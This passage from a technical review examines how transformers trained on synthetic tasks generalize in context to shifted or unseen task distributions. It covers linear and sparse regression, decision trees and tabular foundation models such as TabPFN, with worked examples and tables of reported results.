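These results help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Transformers trained on a large cap solve tasks on the far side of the sphere, but Hill and colleagues found that transformers fail on weight vectors perpendicular to a training subspace. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the perpendicular tasks are harder because their inner product with the training tasks is zero, which makes them dissimilar. But a task opposite the pole has a strongly negative inner product with the pole and is perpendicular to many other vectors in the cap.

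The span of the training tasks better explains which new linear tasks the model can learn in context. Even a small cap of the sphere spans the whole space, so every task on the sphere is a linear combination of training tasks. When the training tasks all lie in a subspace, a task vector perpendicular to it is not a combination of them, and the model has no training examples from which to learn to use that direction.

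However, a deep transformer can fail on a new task even when the task lies within the span of the training tasks. Caps of 15 to 105 degrees span the whole space, as do 64 random vectors in 8 dimensions, yet the transformers trained on them failed on many new tasks. The linear theory would predict success in all these cases if the training prompts were long enough.

With shorter prompts, the theory does predict a gradual version of the failure. One example is a layer that multiplies the average of input times label by a stored matrix, trained on a 15-degree cap in 10 dimensions with 49 examples per prompt. On a long test prompt, it would predict about 96% of the correct answer for a task at the pole, but only about 23% for a task perpendicular to it, because the training tasks vary so little in perpendicular directions. It would again predict about 96% for the task opposite the pole. The transformers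 trained on small caps did badly on that opposite task, so this shrinkage can't be the whole reason for their failure.

A deep transformer thus seems to need training tasks whose span includes the new task and that vary enough to keep it from learning a specialized solution. Symmetry may also matter. The two-subspace experiment had training tasks on both sides of zero in every direction, whereas a cap leaves out the opposites of many of its vectors. This difference might explain why GPT-2 generalized from two small subspaces but not from a hemisphere. Training on a cap together with its mirror image would test this.

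### Measuring how well training and test tasks align

Real training tasks usually vary in every direction, but by different amounts. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate the error of a linear layer when the training and test tasks have any two covariances, C_train and C_test. One part of the error depends on C_test only through the total size of the test tasks. The other is their alignment measure,

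(1/d) · tr(C_test K),

where d is the number of inputs and K is a matrix that depends on the training setup. A high value means poor alignment.

The formula for K is simplest when the number of training prompts is larger than d². Let v be the variance of the training tasks along some direction, as estimated from the finite list. K then multiplies the variance of the test tasks along that direction by

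q/(v + s) + (s/(v + s))².

Here q reflects the layer's error in training, and s is the sum of the noise variance and the average task variance, divided by the number of examples per dimension. The layer recovers a fraction v/(v + s) of the weight in that direction and misses the remaining s/(v + s), which determines the second term. If the training tasks never vary along a direction, the layer misses all of the weight there, as in the subspace theory. With two examples per dimension, an average task variance of 1 and little noise, s is about 0.5. The second term is then about 0.11 for v = 1, but 0.70 for v = 0.1.

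Letey and colleagues tested the measure on a 2-layer transformer with softmax attention, fixing the training covariance and varying the test covariance. The measure ranked the test distributions by the transformer's error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A much simpler measure, the trace of C_test times the inverse of C_train, reached 0.96, while a standard similarity score for matrices reached only 0.39. The two covariances had the same principal directions in all these tests, so the experiment does not show how well the measure works when those directions differ.

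According to the theory, adding training tasks can also increase the linear layer's error if the test tasks vary mostly in directions where the training tasks vary little. When the list is short, concentrating the training tasks on the most important directions can work better than training on the test distribution, because the layer then learns a few directions well instead of many badly. This advantage fades as the list grows, and concentrating the tasks too much increases the error.

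### Heavy-tailed training tasks

Another way to cover more of the space is to include occasional extreme tasks in training. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) compared normally distributed weight vectors with Student-t ones, which have heavier tails, at the same variance. They used 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, with fewer degrees giving heavier tails. The test tasks were normally distributed, with means increasingly far from zero.

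Their theory bounds the average distance between the Bayes predictor's posterior and the true task θ. The main term of the bound is proportional to log(1/π(θ))/T, where π is the density of the training tasks and T is the length of the prompt. A task less likely under the training distribution therefore takes more examples to identify. For a one-dimensional task ten standard deviations from the mean, log(1/π) is about 51 under the normal distribution but only about 10 under the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

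With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the linear regression results matched this prediction. Models trained on lighter-tailed distributions did best when the shift was small, and heavier-tailed ones did best when it was large. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage even on large shifts. This is consistent with a second theorem, whose bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks gets worse as the tails get heavier. A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains few extreme tasks, and those few may not be representative.

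The experiment doesn't show that faster identification of the task causes the advantage on large shifts. With up to 64 examples in a prompt, ridge regression hardly shrinks even a distant weight vector unless the labels are very noisy, so its normal prior should do little harm. Heavy-tailed tasks also produce much larger labels in training, and training on larger labels reduced the errors on large coefficients in the experiments of Naim and colleagues. Training on normal tasks with a wider spread, so that their labels reach a similar size, would help separate the two explanations.

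## Sparse regression, and models trained on sparse and dense functions together

Besides restricting training tasks to a cap or a subspace of weight vectors, researchers have restricted them to sparse functions, in which most weights are zero and the positions of the nonzero weights are chosen at random for each prompt. Dense functions have no zero weights. Transformers trained only on sparse functions do badly on dense ones. Span and symmetry give no reason to expect this, because sparse weight vectors span the whole space and point in both directions along every axis.

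### Why Lasso beats least squares on sparse functions

Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. With k examples, it minimizes

(1/(2k)) · ‖Xw − y‖² + α Σ|wᵢ|,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true weights are (2, 0) and the only example is the input (2, 1) with label 4. Least squares picks the shortest weight vector that fits, (1.6, 0.8), and predicts 4 for the query (1, 3). With a very small α, Lasso picks the fitting vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is (2, 0), with a sum of 2 instead of 2.4, and it gives the correct prediction, 2. One example is not enough to be sure, since (0, 4) fits too, but further examples would soon rule that out.

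Ridge regression penalizes the square of each weight, so shrinking a weight that is already small barely reduces the penalty. Lasso's penalty falls at the same rate all the way to zero, so weights that contribute little to the fit end up at exactly zero. The lasso solution has no general formula. A common method for finding it, iterative soft-thresholding, alternates a gradient step with a step that moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, the weights 2, 0.3 and −0.8 become 1.5, 0 and −0.3.

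### How close the trained model comes to Lasso

Garg and colleagues trained their standard transformer on functions of 20 inputs with three non-zero weights and exact labels. The errors below are normalized. The least-squares values come from the formula 1 − k/20, which also holds for sparse weights because the inputs have no preferred direction.

| Method | Error with 5 examples | Error with 10 examples |
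|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Least squares | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The transformer clearly uses the sparsity. Its small lead over Lasso at 5 examples means little, because the researchers chose Lasso's α from five values based on the error at 10 examples.

Neither method is close to the best possible. With exact labels, four examples are enough to identify which three of the 20 weights are nonzero, and a program could find them by trying all 1,140 combinations. The Bayes predictor, which perfect training would produce, therefore has zero error from four examples onwards, whereas the transformer's error with five examples is 0.58.

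Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate Lasso. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) constructs one that needs far fewer layers. Each layer multiplies the gradient by a stored matrix suited to the covariance of the inputs, then uses the result in a soft-thresholding step. With enough examples, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer.

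In experiments by Liu and colleagues with three non-zero weights out of 20, a 12-layer GPT-2 model given 10 examples was more accurate than 12 steps of ordinary soft-thresholding. This shows that one layer can achieve more than one step, but not that the model beats Lasso, which usually takes many more steps to compute. Older networks that learn to solve sparse regression problems train on a single fixed set of example inputs, and they failed when Liu and colleagues changed those inputs. The transformers, which had trained on new inputs in every prompt, did well.

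The transformers also learned where the non-zero weights could be. When the non-zero weights were always among the first 10 coordinates, in both training and testing, the transformers' errors fell substantially, while most other methods hardly improved. Lasso treats all coordinates alike, so a model that relies on this restriction is not computing plain Lasso. It would probably do badly if the non-zero weights were among the other 10 coordinates instead, but the researchers did not test this.

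### Training on one kind and testing on the other

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained one transformer on dense functions of 20 inputs and another on functions with only two non-zero weights. Both models were the same size as the 2022 model but trained on about a billion prompts instead of 32 million. They scaled the weights so that labels had the same variance in both cases. Each model did well on its own kind of function and poorly on the other, and because of the scaling, larger labels can't explain the failures.

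Least squares has the same error on sparse functions as on dense ones, 0.2 with 16 examples, whereas a method that uses sparsity can recover a sparse function almost exactly from that many. The model trained only on dense functions would therefore do poorly on sparse prompts if it had learned least squares, so its weakness there is not evidence that it learned something else.

Lasso also gets worse on dense functions, but only when the prompt is short. By a rough calculation, its error with 16 examples and a very small penalty would be about 0.3, compared with 0.2 for least squares. From 20 examples onwards, only the true weights fit exact labels, so Lasso would find them as well. A method that always fits two non-zero weights would have an error of 0.6 or higher however long the prompt was, because even the two largest weights of a dense function account for only about 40% of its average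 squared label.

Testing the sparse specialist on prompts of different lengths should therefore show which method it resembles. If its error on dense functions approaches zero after 20 examples, Lasso is a good description of it. If the error stays high, the model has learned a procedure that works only at the sparsity it was trained on. That procedure would still be an algorithm, and it would do better than Lasso on the training prompts. Yadlowsky and colleagues compared their transformers with one another, which supports their conclusion that performance suffers outside the training distribution but does not show which of these two cases holds.

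A single linear attention layer would avoid this problem. With unlimited training tasks, what it learns depends on the tasks only through the average of wwᵀ, which is the same for the sparse and dense functions here. It would treat both kinds alike, but it also could not take advantage of sparsity. The deeper model fails on dense functions because it learned to exploit sparsity.

### A model trained on both kinds

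Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a third model on an equal mixture of prompts from sparse and dense functions. It was nearly as accurate as each specialist on that specialist's own functions. Other proportions gave similar results as long as neither kind was too rare, and the small differences shrank as the prompts got longer. The researchers call this near-optimal, but they compared the model with the specialists, which may fall short of the Bayes predictor.

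How well a model handles both kinds of function depends on its size, particularly for sparse functions. Models with 1.2 million and 9.5 million parameters did about equally well on dense prompts, and one with 0.2 million did worse. On sparse prompts, the two smaller models were much less accurate than the largest.

The researchers also varied the number of non-zero weights across the whole range, with 16 examples per prompt. The mixed model performed about as well as the better specialist throughout. Its predictions were almost identical to the sparse specialist's on very sparse functions and to the dense specialist's on very dense ones. With about four non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists.

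One would expect the change at about four non-zero weights. If the sparse method finds the two largest weights and fits only those, a rough calculation for 16 examples gives it an error of 0.08 with three non-zero weights, 0.15 with four and 0.22 with five. Least squares has an error of 0.20 in all three cases. It becomes more accurate than the sparse method between four and five, so a model that used the more accurate method would switch there.

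### Weighting the two classes by their probability

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives the best prediction for a mixture of function classes. Let mᵢ(P) be the Bayes prediction for prompt P if its function came from class i. The Bayes prediction for the mixture is

Σ βᵢ mᵢ(P), with βᵢ proportional to αᵢpᵢ(P),

where αᵢ is the share of class i in training (not Lasso's penalty) and pᵢ(P) is the probability density of the prompt under that class.

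A small example has two-dimensional inputs and two function classes with equal shares. In the dense class, both weights are normal with variance 1. In the sparse class, one weight, chosen at random, is zero and the other is normal with variance 2. The labels have noise of variance 0.1. The examples are (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with a label that we vary. The query is (0, 1), so the correct answer is the second weight.

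| Second label | Probability of the sparse class | Sparse prediction | Dense prediction | Mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

For example, when the second label is 0.5, the density of the two labels is 0.0192 under the sparse class and 0.0210 under the dense class. The sparse class therefore has probability 0.0192/0.0402, or 48%, and the mixed prediction is 52% of the dense one. The weighting identifies the class gradually as evidence builds up, so the model needs no separate step to do so.

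Panwar and colleagues tested the formula on a mixture whose Bayes predictor they could compute exactly. Each weight vector had 10 entries, and the first entry was 3 in one class and −3 in the other. At every prompt length, the transformer's errors and the weights implied by its predictions almost exactly matched those of the Bayes predictor for the mixture. Models trained on dense and sparse functions together also matched models trained on each kind alone, but the researchers did not have the exact Bayes predictor for comparison in this case.

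The formula is a worse fit for the experiment with two non-zero weights. The labels there were exact, and no function with two non-zero weights can fit 16 exact examples from a function with four. Given such examples, the sparse class has probability zero, so the Bayes predictor for the mixture would use only least squares. The mixed model predicted as if the labels or its own calculations contained some error. This helped, because by the rough calculation above, the sparse method is still more accurate than least squares with three or four non-zero weights.

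Bai and colleagues' validation procedure for choosing among noise levels would also blend the two predictions where both methods are about equally accurate. The intermediate predictions therefore fit either explanation, as long as the Bayesian one allows for some noise. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested whether such blending extends to classes as different as lines and sinusoids.

### Adapting to a wider range of sparsity

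More recently, *TabPFN* (2025) compared a pretrained transformer of the same name, built for tabular data, with Lasso on linear functions of 100 inputs, of which 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 had non-zero weights. The prompts had 50 or 500 examples, with noise ranging from slight to overwhelming. The researchers tuned Lasso's penalty on a separate set of 1,000 examples, an advantage the transformer did not have.

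With uncorrelated inputs, the transformer tended to beat Lasso when there were at most 10 non-zero weights, and by a wider margin with more examples and less noise. One reason is that Lasso shrinks the large weights along with the small ones. In a setting with 500 examples and 10 non-zero weights, all equal to 1, Lasso's average estimate of those weights was off by about 0.16 and the transformer's by about 0.05. Two other sparse methods, SCAD and MCP, avoid most of this shrinkage and tended to beat the transformer on the sparsest functions.

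### A robustness guarantee for models trained on mixtures

*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a transformer trained on tasks of several difficulty levels can adapt to each of them, even if the test tasks follow a somewhat different distribution. The tasks in the theorem are nonlinear functions, which are easier to learn when they are smoother. The theorem does not cover sparse linear regression, but a second version covers functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs.

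They measure the shift by the chi-squared divergence between the distribution μ of test tasks and the distribution π of training tasks:

χ²(μ, π) = ∫ (dμ/dπ)² dπ − 1.

Here dμ/dπ is how many times as likely a task is in testing as in training. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If half the training tasks and all the test tasks are sparse, the ratio is 2 on the sparse tasks and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is 4 · ½ − 1 = 1. If only 1% of the training tasks were sparse, it would be 99. The divergence is infinite if the test distribution gives positive probability to a set of tasks that has zero probability in training.

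Let β be the smoothness of the test functions, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. For every test distribution whose divergence from the training tasks of smoothness β is at most κ, the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

C · n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where C depends on neither n nor κ. With one input, ten times as many examples cut this bound by a factor of 4.6 for β = 1 and 6.3 for β = 2. The model does not need to be told the smoothness. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates by knowing the test distribution, provided that no task is more than a fixed number of times likelier in testing than in training.

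The proof splits the error into two parts. One is the error of the Bayes predictor, which learns every task in the training distribution at the right rate, including the rare ones. The other comes from the transformer's failure to match the Bayes predictor, and its bound is

4R · √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E),

where R is the largest absolute value the functions can take and E is the transformer's excess training loss over the Bayes predictor. A larger shift makes the transformer's imperfections more costly, but a lower training loss can compensate. If χ² + 1 is 100 times larger, E must be 100 times smaller. This is why the theorem requires a larger network and more training prompts as κ grows, and it gives no specific size for either. It also assumes that training finds the best network of that size.

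In experiments with functions of five inputs, Ma and colleagues tested a 24-layer transformer on functions with some of the random coefficients drawn from between 0 and 1, instead of between −1 and 1 as in training. All these functions could also have appeared in training. The transformer was almost as accurate as before the change and still did better on smoother functions. The divergence of this shift is 1 for a single coefficient but 2^m − 1 for m independent coefficients, so a mild change to many coefficients can give a large divergence.

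The guarantee does not cover most of the shifts in the earlier experiments, whatever the value of κ. In the theorem, a task includes the distributions of the inputs and the noise, so if training kept either one fixed, changing it makes the divergence infinite. The table applies the same measure to linear functions, although normally distributed weights would violate the theorem's assumption that the functions are bounded.

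| Shift | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|
| Only one kind of function, after an equal mixture of two | 1 |
| Standard normal weights halved, 20 inputs | about 3,900 |
| Standard normal weights doubled or tripled | infinite |
| Uniform coefficients between −10 and 10, after −1 to 1 | infinite |
| New normally distributed tasks, after a fixed list | infinite |
| Tasks outside the training cap or subspace | infinite |
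| Dense functions after sparse ones, or the reverse | infinite |
| New input distribution or noise variance, after a fixed one | infinite |

When the divergence is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the model may still do well. Doubling the weights hardly hurt the 2022 model, and models trained on long enough lists of tasks did well on tasks outside those lists. Sparse functions have zero probability under the dense training distribution, yet least squares is exactly as accurate on them as on dense functions.

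## Decision trees, and tabular models trained on synthetic data

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input to compute its output. The output jumps between values instead of changing smoothly, and no formula comparable to least squares gives the best predictor. Some researchers have trained transformers only on random trees. Others have trained them on many kinds of synthetic tables, and the resulting models now compete with the best conventional methods on real data.

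### Random trees with 20 inputs

Garg and colleagues trained their standard transformer on decision trees of depth 4 with 20 input coordinates. Each tree has 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves, which hold the possible outputs. Each internal node tests one randomly chosen coordinate and sends the input right if that coordinate is positive and left otherwise. The leaf values are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

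Suppose a tree of depth 2 checks the sign of the third coordinate at its first node and the sign of the second coordinate at the node to the right. The input (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) goes right at the first node, because 0.7 is positive, and then left, because −1.2 is negative. If the leaf there holds 0.9, the output is 0.9. Changing the first coordinate would not affect the output, nor would changing −1.2 to −0.1.

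The researchers compared the transformer with two conventional methods. At each node, greedy tree learning chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the labels on either side. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives each method's error with 100 examples.

| Method | Given the inputs | Given only their signs |
|---|---|---|
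| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Garg and colleagues tuned both conventional methods for 100 examples, so poor settings don't explain the gap. But the transformer had already trained on 32 million random trees, from which it could learn that every threshold is zero, every tree has depth 4 and all coordinates are equally likely. With the threshold fixed at zero, the first node has only 20 candidate splits, one per coordinate. A method that has to find the threshold has 1,980, because it can split 100 examples in 99 places along each coordinate.

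Having the signs does not give the conventional methods everything the transformer could learn in training. The labels are exact, and two leaves almost never hold the same value, so examples with equal labels must come from the same leaf. Neither conventional method uses this fact. Greedy learning chooses splits by how much they reduce the variance of the labels, and the correct first split reduces it by only about 6% on average. With 100 examples, the best of the 19 irrelevant coordinates would typically appear to reduce it by about 4% by chance. By a rough calculation, a learner that knew the tree distribution and had unlimited computing time would have an error of about 0.02, so the transformer is not close to the best possible error either.

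### Shifts that a tree learner should survive

The published tests of this model used only prompts from its training distribution. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) also covers random trees and reports that a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly performed as well as a standard one. Nobody appears to have published a test of a transformer trained on random trees with tree prompts from a different distribution.

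Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number, or each coordinate by its own positive factor, leaves their signs unchanged, so neither the labels nor the best prediction should change. Testing the tree model this way would be revealing, because rescaling the inputs was among the changes that hurt the linear model most. Nothing in the tree model's architecture makes it ignore the size of the raw numbers it receives.

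Multiplying the leaf values by ten should multiply the prediction by ten, because the best predictor depends on which labels are equal, not on their size. The polynomial models of Naim and colleagues failed a similar test. Moving the mean of the inputs to 2 would be less informative, because about 91% of inputs would then reach the same leaf, and always predicting that leaf's value would already give an error of about 0.18.

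Other shifts should cause errors even for a perfect learner of the training class. If every threshold moved from 0 to 0.5, a tree with the right coordinates but the old threshold would send 57% of inputs down the wrong branch at least once. XGBoost and greedy learning would lose much less accuracy when given the raw inputs, because they search for thresholds. On trees of depth 5, a learner that found the first four levels perfectly would still have to average pairs of leaves, which gives an error of 0.5. Shallower trees should not add error, because a depth-3 tree is equivalent to a depth-4 tree whose last splits don't change the output.

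A failure on rescaled inputs would therefore count against the claim that the model had learned to fit these trees, but a failure on moved thresholds would not, because the model could fit the training data without learning to detect them.

### Learning thresholds and building deeper trees

A model can learn to find thresholds if they vary in training. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, prove this for a very simple case. The inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 up to an unknown threshold and 0 above it. The largest input with label 1 is a good estimate of the threshold, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples.

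Their model is one softmax attention head that averages the inputs, scoring each input x with label y as λy + μx. Large values of λ and μ concentrate the attention on the largest input with label 1. For example, if 0.2 and 0.5 have label 1 and 0.7 has label 0, setting both parameters to 20 gives an estimate of 0.499. Gradient descent first balances the two parameters and then keeps increasing them, ever more slowly.

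With m training tasks of n examples each and a test prompt of length N, the error on a new threshold is at most of order 1/min(m, n) + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. A longer test prompt therefore reduces only the second term. The bound holds only for thresholds within the training range and away from its lower end, and the input to split on is specified in advance.

The nearest evidence on deeper trees comes from a model with a different design. In *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on depth-2 trees to choose splits. To build a tree, a program calls the transformer at the first node, divides the data and calls it again on each part. On one group of 13 datasets, the depth-3 trees built this way had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of the best conventional algorithm at 2.5. Because the program handles the repeated splitting,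 the result does not show that a transformer that predicts labels directly could handle deeper trees.

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) covers conjunctions, which are related to these trees but simpler. A conjunction is true only if every condition in a chosen set holds. Transformers trained on conjunctions still worked under a moderate change in how many conditions each function used, but they did worse when functions used more than about 80% of the possible conditions on average.

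### From random functions to real tables

TabPFN, the tabular model compared with Lasso in the previous section, applies the same training method to a much broader class of functions. For each training prompt, a program creates a random process, often a structural causal model, in which some variables determine others through random functions. The program generates a table from this process, and the transformer is given some rows with their labels and must predict the labels of the rest. Perfect training would again produce the Bayes predictor, with the program's distribution over processes as its prior.

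*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares the synthetic-data generators used to train many such models. The table below combines its account with the size limits that the developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Model | Year | Synthetic training data | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | Causal models and random neural networks | 1,000 | 100 |
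| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | Causal models | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | More varied causal models | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | More varied causal models | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | Adjusted towards wide tables, grouped rows and columns with many categories | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

No real table comes from the synthetic data generator, so using these models in practice always involves a shift from training. A second shift can occur within a table, when the rows to predict follow a different distribution from the rows in the context. Success on ordinary benchmarks shows that a model can handle the first shift, but it is no evidence that the model can handle the second.

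### Training on nothing but random trees

den Breejen, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers*, kept TabPFN's architecture and changed the generator. They drew 1,024 random inputs with unrelated random targets, then fitted a decision tree of depth 1 to 25 to this noise. The tree then labelled new random inputs, and the program sorted the labels into classes. Unlike the 2022 trees, these have thresholds that vary. The columns are also uncorrelated, which makes the tables unrealistic, as the researchers intended.

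They tested the models on a benchmark of medium-sized real tables. The figures below are normalized accuracies on the seven tables with only numerical columns. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the real table and changes its weights, so only the first column of results measures in-context learning.

| Training data | In context | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.57 |
| TabPFN's generator | 0.64 | 0.82 |
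| Random trees | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The model trained only on random trees did worse in context than the one trained on TabPFN's more realistic data, but what it learned still carried over to real tables. On a second benchmark of 94 datasets, its average rank among 28 methods was 15.7 without fine-tuning, ahead of linear regression (18.5), single decision trees (19.7) and nearest neighbours (20.5). The model trained on both kinds of data had an average rank of 9.7, about level with XGBoost at 9.8.

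These models were trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows, but their accuracy kept improving with up to 8,192 rows of context. This may be because they have no position encodings, unlike the GPT-2 models that failed on prompts longer than those in training.

### What success on real tables shows

The strongest evidence that these models are general is their performance on tables they weren't designed for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study with Prior Labs among its affiliations, compares three tabular transformers with eight conventional methods on 142 real datasets. The transformers led on small tables with randomly chosen test rows, even though the study tuned the conventional methods separately for each dataset.

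Tabular transformers handle a wider range of problems than any model in the earlier sections, but this does not show that they extrapolate better. The generators of their synthetic training data already cover many kinds of relationship, and Le and colleagues point out that the data for recent models include decision trees and groups of trees. A real table that is new to a model may therefore still resemble its training data. In experiments by den Breejen and colleagues, changing only the generator changed accuracy on the same real tables, so the training distribution accounts for a good part of the models' success.

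Preprocessing also removes some shifts before they reach the network. Den Breejen and colleagues transformed every column to a normal distribution, in both synthetic and real tables, to keep the two alike. After this step, it no longer matters whether a column gives lengths in metres or millimetres. TabPFN-3.5 also receives the rank of each value among the context rows, which stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of a column. The tree transformer from 2022 would have to learn to ignore the scale of its inputs, whereas these models get much of that ability from their preprocessing.

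### When the new rows differ from the context

The synthetic tables usually draw context and query rows from the same process, so training doesn't expose a model to shifts between them. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared seven methods on nine real datasets with this kind of shift. They conclude that tree-based methods are the better choice under such shifts. TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 4.25 on the shifted rows, behind the tree-based methods CatBoost (2.0) and XGBoost (2.25).

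However, TabPFN v2 also ranked only 4.0 on ordinary test rows from the same datasets, with CatBoost again at 2.0. The shift hardly changed TabPFN v2's rank, so it can't be the main reason the model lost. Table size may explain this better, since the researchers used up to 50,000 rows and TabPFN v2 was built for 10,000. Its accuracy was closer to XGBoost's when only the inputs changed than when the relationship between inputs and labels changed. A changed relationship misleads any method that relies on the context rows, as it did with linear functions.

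Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular transformers on up to three datasets each. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and fell most when models predicted lead levels in children from households at a different level of poverty. Models that did better on unshifted rows generally did better on shifted ones too. The same is true of conventional methods.

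The study did not run any conventional methods, so it can't show whether in-context learning makes the losses larger. The credit-risk dataset had only 278 ordinary test rows, so the score on them has a sampling error of about 0.03. The comparison between synthetic and real training data is also unreliable, because Loza and colleagues put TabPFN and Google's TabFM in the real-data group while describing both as trained on synthetic tables.

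In the broader comparison in *Beyond IID*, the transformers remained competitive on tables with up to 100,000 rows when the test rows came from a later period than the context. They did worse than conventional methods when the test rows came from unseen groups, such as a new hospital, and on larger tables. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 now matches the best conventional methods on both kinds of shift for tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned conventional neural networks still perform best when larger tables are included. Prior Labs gave its models the group label on some of the grouped datasets, which departs slightly from the benchmark's procedure.

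Choosing different context rows has had only a small effect under temporal shift. *TabDivER* (2026) describes a method that retrieves more varied rows for each prediction. On datasets whose test rows come from a later period than the context rows, the method raised TabPFN v2's ROC-AUC from 0.904 to 0.909 but lowered that of TabICL, a similar model, from 0.919 to 0.916.

### Training for drift, and detecting it

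If the problem is that the training data contains no shifts, the generator could include them. Drift-Resilient TabPFN does this by training on data from causal models that change over time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested it on 14 datasets with various shifts. On average, it did 1.4 percentage points worse than the ordinary model on shifted data, and 2.2 points worse on the datasets where the shift was harmful. Several of the datasets came from image collections, whose shifts have little to do with gradual change over time, so training on one kind of shift evidently did not prepare the model for others.

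Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a way to detect harmful shifts without labels for the new rows. They briefly retrain the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new rows while staying correct on a small set of labelled ordinary rows. These two aims conflict less when the new rows have shifted, so the error on the labelled rows falls further than it would if the new rows were ordinary. The method raises an alarm when this error is lower than in nearly all of K trial runs on ordinary data.

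If the cutoff is set at the lowest fraction α of K trial runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, but in the main experiments the researchers used known shifted data to choose the learning rate. They also prove that the error falls further under sufficiently severe shifts, but the proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets they checked. The weaker conflict that the method relies on appeared on nine of them.

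## Functions outside every class in training

Tabular transformers train on so many kinds of function that it is hard to tell whether a real table is new to them. But researchers can train a small model on one or two function classes and then test it on a function outside those classes. Models have succeeded on some of these tests and failed on others, depending largely on how the new functions relate to those in training.

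### From neural networks to linear functions

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on random two-layer neural networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), summed over i = 1, …, 100.

The entries of each wᵢ came from a standard normal distribution, and each αᵢ came from a normal distribution with variance 2/100. Given 100 examples, the transformer had a normalized error of 0.17 on new networks. A network of the same shape, fitted to the examples with a variant of gradient descent, had the same error.

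The researchers then tested the transformer on linear functions. The last column of the table is a rough calculation explained below.

| Examples | Transformer | Fitted network | Least squares | Ridge regression, penalty 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.008 |

Linear functions are less new to this model than they seem. Since t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t), two hidden units with opposite weights can represent any linear function exactly. Random weights almost never pair up in this way, so training would not have produced a purely linear function, but every training function had a large linear part. Because max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, each network splits into

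f(x) = ½ Σ αᵢ(wᵢ·x) + ½ Σ αᵢ|wᵢ·x|.

The first sum is linear and accounts for half of the average squared label. The second accounts for the other half, and about two thirds of that half comes from a multiple of the length of x. The remaining 17% or so of the average squared label is also the transformer's error with 100 examples, so the transformer may have learned little about each network beyond its two simplest parts.

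To do well in training, the model had to fit a linear function and treat the rest of the label as something like noise. The variance of that remainder is about 3.5 and the variance of each linear weight is 1/2, so the suitable method is ridge regression with a penalty of 7. Its errors on exactly linear functions would be close to the transformer's. The transformer learns these functions more slowly than least squares because it allows for curvature they don't have. The transfer is good evidence that the transformer performs a kind of regression, but it only weakly supports the claim that the transformer can go beyond its training class.

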